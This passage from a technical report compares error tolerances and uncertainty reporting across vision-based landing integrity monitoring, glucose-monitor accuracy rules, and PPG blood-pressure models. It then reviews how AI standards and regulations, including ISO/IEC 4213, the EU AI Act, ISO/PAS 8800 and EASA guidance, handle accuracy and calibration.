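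The check also depends on σ. If the true errors are 20% larger than stated, a false-alarm rate set at one in 100,000 becomes about one in 3,000. If σ is too large, the check misses more faults. Valentin and colleagues recommend slight underconfidence because they say it keeps the check sensitive, which contradicts their explanation. Overestimating σ is still safer than underestimating it if the software also calculates a protection level, because that bound then widens to cover the faults the check might miss.

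Bruvik and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, derived that protection level. For each axis it is:

$$\text{PL} = g_{\max}\,\lambda + k\,\sigma$$

The second term covers ordinary noise, as in the satellite formula, and the first covers an undetected fault. Here λ is the size of the inconsistency that the check misses with the permitted probability, and *g* is how far a fault shifts the position per unit of inconsistency it causes. The software calculates *g* for a fault at each corner, assuming the most harmful direction, and uses the largest value.

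In a simulation with four corners and errors of 1 pixel, the protection level along the flight path exceeded 700 m at a distance of 2 km from the runway. The sideways and vertical levels were between 24 and 52 m. When other instruments supplied the aircraft's exact orientation, the level along the flight path fell below 140 m, the sideways level fell to about 2.5 m, and the vertical level fell to about 6 m. At 1 km, increasing the number of keypoints from four to thirty reduced the level along the flight path from over 400 m to under 26 m.

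These results used an integrity risk of one in 100,000, 50 times the LPV-200 figure. Under the same assumptions, meeting the LPV-200 figure would raise the protection levels by only about a fifth, so the results depend more on the assumptions than on the target. The most important assumption is that each corner has a gross fault once in 10,000 images, independently of the other corners. Bruvik and colleagues say they assumed this rate because nobody has a calibrated fault model for neural-network keypoints.

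With four corners, the check can handle only one faulty corner at a time. At the assumed fault rate, two or more faults occur together about six times in 100 million images, which is negligible here. At one fault per 1,000 images, multiple faults would account for more than half of the permitted risk. Above about 1.3 faults per 1,000 images, the method couldn't give any finite protection level. Glare or an unfamiliar runway marking could also affect several corners at once. Valentin and colleagues warn that the check gets worse as the corners' errors become more correlated, and can't detect a fault at all if they are perfectly correlated.

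### Accuracy rules for glucose devices

Makers of glucose meters have to meet limits on observed errors. The international standard for home meters, ISO 15197:2013, requires tests on blood from at least 100 people, with two readings per person on each of three batches of test strips, for a total of at least 600 readings. In each batch, at least 95% of readings must fall within 15 mg/dL of a laboratory measurement if the true glucose level is below 100 mg/dL, and within 15% if it is 100 mg/dL or higher. Across all batches, 99% of readings must also fall in the two safest zones of an error grid, which grades errors by their likely harm.

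Continuous monitors use a sensor under the skin and typically give a reading every few minutes. In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) created a category for *integrated* monitors, whose readings can go directly to other devices such as automated insulin pumps. The rules for this category, known as special controls, set the following limits.

| Device reading | Tolerance around the true value | Required share of readings |
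|---|---|---|
| Below 70 mg/dL | ±15 mg/dL | More than 85% |
| Below 70 mg/dL | ±40 mg/dL | More than 98% |
| 70–180 mg/dL | ±15% | More than 70% |
| 70–180 mg/dL | ±40% | More than 99% |
| Above 180 mg/dL | ±15% | More than 80% |
| Above 180 mg/dL | ±40% | More than 99% |
| Whole range | ±20% | More than 87% |

To pass, a monitor needs the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for its share of sufficiently accurate readings to exceed the limit. With 300 independent readings below 70 mg/dL, about 89% must be within 15 mg/dL to satisfy the 85% rule. ISO 15197 has no such margin for chance.

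In the clinical study, the FDA also allows no readings below 70 mg/dL when the true value is above 180 mg/dL, and none above 180 when the true value is below 70. If a study finds no such error in 1,000 independent low readings, it shows only that the rate is probably below 0.3%, by the same calculation as for braking tests. For trends, at most 1% of readings may show glucose rising by more than 1 mg/dL per minute when it is really falling by more than 2, and the same limit applies in the other direction.

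ISO 15197 groups errors by the true glucose value, which shows how well a meter works for people whose glucose is low. The FDA groups them by the device's reading, the only value available to a patient or an insulin pump, so its limits can be used as rough prediction intervals. For example, if the monitor performs in daily use as it did in the study, a reading of 60 mg/dL means the true value is between 45 and 75 mg/dL in more than 85% of cases.

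Neither set of rules requires a device to state an uncertainty for each reading. The rough interval is the same for every reading of 60 mg/dL, although some readings are much less reliable than others. For instance, a sensor can read falsely low when its wearer lies on it. A monitor could pass with large errors concentrated in such situations if those situations were rare enough in the study.

### How error grids weight mistakes

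An error of 50 mg/dL in a glucose reading can be harmless or dangerous. If the true value is 300 mg/dL and the meter shows 250, the patient needs insulin either way. If the true value is 55 and the meter shows 105, the patient doesn't notice a dangerously low level and may not eat the sugar they need.

Clarke and colleagues introduced an error grid in 1987 to classify glucose readings by how their errors affect treatment. It plots each reading against the true value and divides the plot into five zones. Readings in zone A are accurate enough to lead to the right treatment, and those in zone B have larger errors with little or no effect on treatment. Readings in zone C lead to unnecessary treatment, and those in zone D fail to show a dangerous glucose level. Readings in zone E lead to the opposite of the right treatment, as when a patient with a true value of 50 mg/dL sees 190 and injects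 insulin.

In Clarke's grid, a tiny change in a reading can move it directly from zone A to zone D. ISO 15197 uses a later version with smoother transitions, which Parkes and colleagues published in 2000 after surveying 100 clinicians. The surveillance error grid of 2014 replaces the zones with a continuous risk score based on ratings from 206 clinicians.

Engineers could draw a similar grid for braking at each speed, plotting predicted against true obstacle distance. The worst zone would contain obstacles that are inside the stopping distance but are predicted to be well beyond it. Unlike RMSE, the grid would give almost no weight to errors for obstacles far beyond the stopping distance. But like the glucose grids, it would ignore σ.

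### Blood pressure from optical pulse signals

Researchers have begun to test uncertainty estimates for individual readings from wearable sensors. Photoplethysmography (PPG) shines light on the skin and measures how the reflected or transmitted light changes with each heartbeat. *A Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification Techniques in Deep Learning* (Bench, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2025) uses PPG signals to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, which is a classification task, and to estimate blood pressure, which is a regression task. It compares eight uncertainty methods, though not every method suited both tasks.

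For classification, ECE and three related measures ranked the methods similarly. A fourth, which compares predicted entropy with the error rate, ranked them very differently, which the team attributes to a flaw in that measure. The regression metrics agreed less. When the larger network predicted systolic pressure (the higher of the two blood pressure values) for patients who also appeared in the training data, dropout had the best CRPS, a conformal method had the best coverage of one-σ intervals, and recalibrated quantile regression had the best ENCE. Three other recalibrated methods tied for the best score on coverage averaged over many probability levels.

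The team also tested the models on new patients. The table shows the larger network's results for systolic pressure. One-σ intervals should contain 68.3% of true values. The coverage figures here are converted from the paper's ratios of actual to nominal coverage.

| Method | Coverage, same patients | Coverage, new patients | ENCE, same patients | ENCE, new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single Gaussian network | 65.5% | 64.9% | 0.133 | 0.109 |
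| With conformal correction | 68.3% | 58.9% | 0.073 | 0.231 |
| Ensemble | 75.6% | 68.3% | 0.103 | 0.041 |
| With one multiplier for σ | 70.4% | 63.5% | 0.082 | 0.107 |

Both corrections improved coverage and ENCE for familiar patients and made them worse for new ones. Bench and colleagues suspect that the patients used for recalibration differed too much from the test patients, or that their implementation has a problem, and they do not firmly conclude which method is best for new patients. Chance may also explain much of the result, because the recalibration data contained 16,200 signals but only 45 patients. If all of a patient's signals had the same error, coverage would vary by about seven percentage points depending on which 45 patients the team chose.

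The team reports a similar problem in classification. Recalibration lowered the ECE of one dropout network from 0.071 to 0.048 overall, but raised it from 0.222 to 0.338 for signals with fibrillation and from 0.023 to 0.229 for those without. The increases within each group are weaker evidence than they look, because the team grouped the signals by the true answer. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 100 signals an 80% chance of fibrillation, about 80 of them will have it. Among those, the model is always right but only 80% confident, so it appears underconfident. Grouping by something known in advance, such as age or skin tone, would be a fairer test.

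A prediction can have a well-calibrated σ and still be too inaccurate to use. For new patients, the ensemble's average error in systolic pressure was 12.3 mmHg, compared with 14.9 mmHg for always predicting the median. If the errors are Gaussian, their standard deviation is about 15 mmHg, while ISO 81060-2, the standard for automatic arm cuffs, allows 8 mmHg. A well-calibrated σ would at least show how large the errors are likely to be. With a prediction of 130 mmHg and a σ of 15 mmHg, there is about a 50% chance that the true value lies outside the "elevated" range of 120–140 mmHg.

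Harris and colleagues wrote their good-practice guide of July 2026, from the same European project, for device manufacturers and clinicians. They recommend that checks of uncertainty reflect how people use a device, particularly when a diagnosis depends on one or a few measurements. They point to data for six benchmark problems, but four of these are classification tasks. One of the four is vascular age, a continuous quantity that the project divided into ten-year groups. This allows the use of familiar classification metrics, but a prediction of 49 for someone aged 51 counts as wrong, while a prediction of 41 for someone aged 49 counts as right.

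### Tolerances, tails and faults

In both fields, someone other than the developer decides how large an error is acceptable. For aircraft, an international body sets the alert limit for each procedure. For glucose, a standards committee and a regulator set the tolerances, and clinicians' judgements inform the error grids. Each tolerance is in the units of the quantity being measured, so every manufacturer has the same target. A regulator could also set a limit for cars, but would have to specify how to calculate it from speed and road conditions, since no single distance suits every situation.

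Glucose monitoring standards allow error rates of about 1% to 30%, which a clinical study can measure directly. Someone who tests four times a day with a meter that only just meets ISO 15197 could get about 15 readings a year outside the two safest zones. Patients can repeat a suspicious test, which makes this rate more tolerable than it would be for a landing. Aviation's limit of two in 10 million is too low to verify by counting failed landings, so engineers calculate the risk from overbounds and assumptions about faults. Depth networks used for braking need an error limit close to aviation's, but their developers have mostly produced the kind of evidence used for glucose meters, and often less.

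Aviation's calculation is credible largely because engineers know a good deal about how satellites fail. The US government's performance standard for civilian GPS limits the chance of a large range error without a timely warning to one in 100,000 per satellite per hour. Decades of records support the assumed fault rates, and the main faults, such as a jump in a satellite's clock, have known causes. Ground stations monitor the satellites continuously, and a fault that affects one user usually shows up elsewhere too.

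A neural network has no comparable fault record. Its faults depend on the image, so a monitoring station can't observe them for every user, and developers have no complete list of the situations that cause them. Retraining may remove some faults and introduce others, which makes earlier records less useful. Developers could estimate a fault rate for fixed conditions by counting gross errors on independent scenes. Showing that a network grossly misplaces a runway corner less than once in 10,000 images would take about 30,000 independent images without a fault, roughly three times the number of LARD images that Valentin and colleagues used for training.

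## What AI standards and laws specify

Regulators of aircraft navigation and glucose monitors set error limits in the units of the quantity being measured. General AI standards and laws mostly don't, and few mention the uncertainty a model reports for a numerical prediction. The clearest example is the 2022 international specification for measuring machine-learning performance, which covers classification but not regression.

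### The international specification for classifiers

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published this specification as ISO/IEC TS 4213. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted it unchanged as *Assessment of Machine Learning Classification Performance* (2023). Most of its metrics start from the confusion matrix, a table that counts how often cases of each true class received each predicted class. Testers use it to calculate precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct), recall (the share of positive cases the model finds) and F1, which combines the two. The specification also covers significance tests for comparing models, along with speed and energy use. It mentions regression only to distinguish it from classification.

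TS 4213 contains no measure of calibration either, not even ECE, the metric researchers usually use. Two of its methods could be mistaken for checks on a classifier's probabilities. One is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the share of positive cases found against the share of negative cases wrongly flagged as the probability threshold varies. In the specification's example, a threshold of 0.9 finds 68% of the positive cases and wrongly flags 2% of the negative ones. If the classifier halved every probability, a threshold of 0.45 would give the same result and the curve wouldn't change. Like AUSE in depth estimation, the ROC curve depends only on the order of the values.

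The other method, Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the difference between two probability distributions. TS 4213 uses it to compare how common each class is in the whole dataset with how often the model predicts it. If 30 of 100 images show a pedestrian and the model reports pedestrians only in 30 of the other 70, the divergence is zero, although every detection is wrong.

The specification lets the tester choose between two ways of averaging a classifier's scores across classes, but requires the tester to report the basis for the choice. In its worked example with three classes, the model finds only 29% of the cases in the rarest class. F1 is 64% if each class counts equally and 88% if each counts in proportion to its size.

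Its rules on test procedure are firmer, and most would suit regression equally well. Testers must use the same test data for every model they compare, keep test cases out of the training data, and never adjust a model's settings on the test set. The specification also recommends against splitting recordings of the same person between the training and test data. This matters for blood pressure estimates, where results can differ greatly between patients included in the training data and new patients.

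### The replacement and the project on uncertainty

A full international standard, ISO/IEC 4213, will replace the specification. According to ISO's *Performance measurement for AI classification, regression, clustering and recommendation tasks*, the draft is in the enquiry phase, when national standards bodies vote and comment on it. The draft entered that phase on 29 May 2026, according to ISS, Serbia's standards institute. DIN, its German counterpart, still lists the July 2026 edition as a draft.

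Regression will therefore have an international standard for performance, but probably not for uncertainty. The draft's abstract mentions only measuring performance. A European draft on computer vision cites the new ISO/IEC 4213 for F1 but gives its own formula for ECE, which suggests that the new standard doesn't define ECE. It seems even less likely to define a measure for a regression model's σ. The final text could still differ from the draft.

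ISO and IEC have a separate project on uncertainty, ISO/IEC TS 25223. ISO's *Recommandations et exigences pour la quantification de l'incertitude dans les systèmes d'IA* gives its scope as general and technical guidance and requirements for developing and using methods that quantify uncertainty in AI systems, along with terminology, the characteristics of selected methods and some applications. The scope doesn't distinguish regression from classification or include a common metric.

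The project is at an early stage. ISS dates its registration to 6 August 2024, at stage 20.00 in ISO's numbering, where publication is 60.60. It was still at 20.00 at the end of May 2026, according to an ISO list that already had ISO/IEC 4213 at stage 40.00. However, a working group has prepared a draft, according to ISO's project page.

BSI, the British standards body, published the original proposal for comment as *Guidance and requirements for uncertainty quantification in AI systems*. The proposal says the project is needed because training data often can't represent every situation that a system will meet, and because good uncertainty estimates can help to monitor the system during use. It lists related standards on robustness, risk management and functional safety, and notes that none covers uncertainty quantification in detail. It justifies including requirements by citing the need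 for "objectively verifiable criteria". DIN assigns the project to a joint working group on functional safety and AI, so it is more promising for safety-critical regression than a general list of metrics would be.

### A European draft for computer vision

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have drafted a standard for cameras and image analysis, *Evaluation methods for accurate computer vision systems* (2026), at the European Commission's request. Its 39 entries on evaluation methods include ECE, the calibration measure for classifiers that TS 4213 lacks. The draft uses the same ECE formula as Guo and colleagues and requires the number of bins to be stated.

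For continuous outputs, the draft lists familiar error measures such as RMSE and mean absolute error. Another is the absolute relative error, which divides each error by the true value *yᵢ* and averages the results over *N* pixels:

$$\text{AbsRel} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\lvert y_i-\hat y_i\rvert}{y_i}$$

If the network predicts 45 m and the true distance is 41 m, the relative error is about 0.10, whether its predicted σ is 1 m or 10 m. Relative error suits braking better than RMSE because it gives more weight to errors at short distances. But like RMSE, it gives overestimates and underestimates of the same size equal weight.

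The draft's clause on depth estimation takes up less than a page. ECE, the only calibration measure among the draft's 39 entries, doesn't apply to distances. A developer could therefore apply the draft's general methods to a depth network without finding out whether the network's σ is the right size. The draft also states that its metrics describe performance under defined test conditions and don't guarantee stable performance elsewhere.

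### Article 15 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to their risk. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. It gives no number for any of these. Providers must declare the levels of accuracy and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use.

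The same article directs the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, in cooperation with organisations such as metrology and benchmarking authorities. This implies that suitable methods don't exist for every kind of system. The article sets no deadline for producing them and doesn't require the Commission to approve any particular metric.

Article 15 does not mention calibration or the uncertainty of a single output. For example, the provider of an exam-marking system, which the Act classifies as high-risk, could declare a mean absolute error of 4 marks out of 100. A school would still not know how likely it is that a student with a predicted mark of 52 truly falls below a pass mark of 50. The same average could also come from a system that is very reliable on essays and poor on mathematics.

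Other parts of the Act narrow the provider's freedom a little. Article 9 requires providers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they defined beforehand and that suit the system's purpose. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe foreseeable circumstances that may affect accuracy, and Annex IV requires technical documentation to explain why the chosen metrics are appropriate. An assessor could use these provisions to question a provider who reports only RMSE for a system whose users depend on σ, but would have no official regression benchmark to compare the system with.

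The high-risk duties don't apply yet. The JRC, the Commission's research centre, described the original timetable as two years after the Act took effect (August 2026) for most high-risk uses and three years (August 2027) for AI in products covered by EU safety laws. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

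### The standards meant to fill in the details

European harmonised standards are meant to turn the Act's general duties into technical specifications. A provider who follows one gets a "presumption of conformity", which the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes as shifting the burden of proof to the authorities. The presumption applies only after the Commission has reviewed the standard and cited it in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission requested standards in ten areas, two of which are accuracy and robustness.

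The work is late. According to a timeline from the Council of the EU, the first request set a deadline of April 2025, and a second moved it to August 2026. In July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, listed a published standard on quality management but none on accuracy. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, an entry in an independent policy tracker, gives 14 October 2026 as the date that standard takes effect under the Act. In August, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* recorded a new, separate project for accuracy, and DIN recorded another for robustness.

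| European standard | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published; takes effect on 14 October 2026 |
| EN 18281 | Evaluation of computer vision | Draft under enquiry from March 2026 |
| EN 18229-4 | Accuracy | Separate project since 4 August 2026 |
| EN 18229-5 | Robustness | Separate project since 4 August 2026 |

The two projects from August can build on an earlier draft, also listed by DIN, that combined accuracy and robustness. But the standard closest to Article 15 is still unfinished. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the accuracy part as not specific to any sector, so that part is unlikely to contain a tolerance in metres for obstacles or in mmHg for blood pressure.

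CEN and CENELEC decided in 2025 to let AI standards skip the final vote if the enquiry has a positive outcome (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). This may also delay improvements, because the drafters address comments from the enquiry in the next version. If an accuracy standard took this route without a test of σ, a national body that asked for one would have to wait for the second edition. CEN and CENELEC call the measure exceptional and temporary.

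### Cars under type approval

Article 15 doesn't apply directly to the braking system of an ordinary car. Before a manufacturer can sell a new model in the EU, an authority has to approve it under separate vehicle laws, a procedure called type approval. The AI Act lists these laws in Section B of Annex I, and only a few of the Act's articles apply to the products they cover. The Act instead requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes future rules for AI safety components in vehicles. Vehicle law could therefore impose accuracy requirements later, but Article 15 doesn't require a carmaker to declare accuracy metrics for its depth network.

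Vehicle rules do set numerical requirements, but these apply to the whole system. UN Regulation No. 152 on emergency braking requires a deceleration of at least 5 m/s² and limits the speed at which a car may hit the target in track tests. These tests check whether the car slows down in time, which matters more than RMSE. But they use a small set of targets on a dry track in good light, so a car could pass them all even if its σ at night were half the correct size.

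For fully automated vehicles, the EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 gives an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. Manufacturers may use other measures if they can demonstrate that the risk isn't unreasonable. Proving that vehicles meet this limit from driving alone would take about 30 million hours without a death, or 1.5 billion km at an average of 50 km/h. The limit doesn't specify how large an error the perception system may make when estimating distance, so the manufacturer has to derive that itself.

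### ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800

Two road-vehicle standards describe how to derive such requirements. ISO 21448:2022, on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers hazards that occur because the design or its performance is inadequate for the situation, even though no part has broken. A typical case is a camera that works as designed but places a dark lorry 10 m too far away at dusk.

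The manufacturer first looks for such weaknesses and the conditions that trigger them. In the lorry example, the triggering condition is low light and the hazardous behaviour is late braking. The manufacturer then sets an acceptance criterion for the remaining risk, such as a maximum accident rate, and a validation target, such as a number of kilometres driven without a certain failure. It must test known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones, and the evidence has to support releasing the car.

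This procedure traces each perception error to its effect on the road, so it addresses these errors more thoroughly than a list of average error measures does. It also fits the finding that errors near the stopping distance matter most. However, ISO 21448 doesn't set a maximum error for distance or a minimum coverage for prediction intervals, so two manufacturers can follow the standard with different criteria if each justifies its own.

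ISO/PAS 8800:2024 extends this approach to AI in road vehicles. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO can publish faster than a full standard. This one covers the risk that an AI component's inadequate outputs or other errors make the vehicle behave unsafely. Developers must turn the vehicle's safety requirements into requirements for the AI component and its data, then argue, with evidence, that the component meets them.

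A predicted σ can enter this argument in two ways. If the planning software uses σ to decide when to brake, an overconfident σ is an unsafe output, so the developer needs a requirement that σ be calibrated. If σ only triggers a fallback, such as slowing down when the camera's estimate is uncertain, the developer mainly needs evidence that σ rises when errors are large, and it may be enough for σ to rank predictions well by their likely error. ISO/PAS 8800 leaves the choice of metric and threshold to the developer in both cases.

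### Aviation guidance on machine learning

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. It covers systems that assist humans or work in teams with them, and sets objectives that applicants should meet to gain approval. Applicants define the conditions in which the system will operate and show that the data represent them.

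EASA's guidance is more explicit about uncertainty than Article 15. Applicants should provide quantified bounds on how much worse a model may perform on new data than in development. Where the system explains its output to the crew, it should also indicate how reliable that output is. A camera landing system, for example, could report a σ or a protection level for the aircraft's height.

The guidance doesn't prescribe ENCE, CRPS or a minimum coverage for such an indication. Its numbers come from existing aviation rules, which for large aeroplanes require a catastrophic failure to be rarer than about once in a billion flight hours. An applicant has to show how the network's errors contribute to that rate. This is the right kind of evidence, but it is hard to produce, because general bounds on a neural network's performance are often far too loose and direct testing would take about three billion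 hours.

### Fixed thresholds or a justified choice

Some standards bodies and regulators fix the measure and the limit, while others leave the choice to the developer. The FDA fixes both for glucose monitors, and the International Civil Aviation Organization does so for aircraft navigation. The proposal for TS 25223 is closer to this approach because it calls for criteria that others can verify. By contrast, the drafters of the European computer vision standard write that no single metric suits every task and that a universal one would give misleading results. The AI Act, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 also leave the choice to the developer, who has to justify it. Among researchers, Fredsgaard and colleagues also favour a separate choice for each use.

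The main argument for fixing metrics in advance is that a developer who chooses them after seeing the results can almost always report an improvement, because recalibration usually improves some metrics and worsens others, as Wibbeke and colleagues found. TS 4213 describes a related problem with significance tests. With ten independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. TS 4213 has no regression metrics, so it requires no correction for testing several of them.

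Fixed metrics can also do harm if they are chosen badly. A standard that set a maximum ENCE of 0.1 for every safety-critical system would rule out aviation's deliberately wide overbounds. A fixed coverage of 90% would be far too low for braking and perhaps unnecessarily strict for a bus timetable. Because researchers agree so little, a universal threshold would probably have to change soon after publication.

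The two positions conflict less if the rules treat the procedure and the limit separately. A general standard can fix the formulas, the minimum number of independent cases and the duty to report results for each relevant group. A sector regulator can then set the tolerance, because it knows the consequences of an error. Article 9 requires metrics to be defined before testing, which already prevents the worst abuse, choosing a metric after seeing the results, at least on paper. The ECE entry in the European draft is a small example of a fixed procedure. It prescribes the formula and requires testers to state the number of bins, but sets no pass mark. The draft doesn't prescribe even this much for σ, so two suppliers can both advertise 90% intervals after testing them in incompatible ways.
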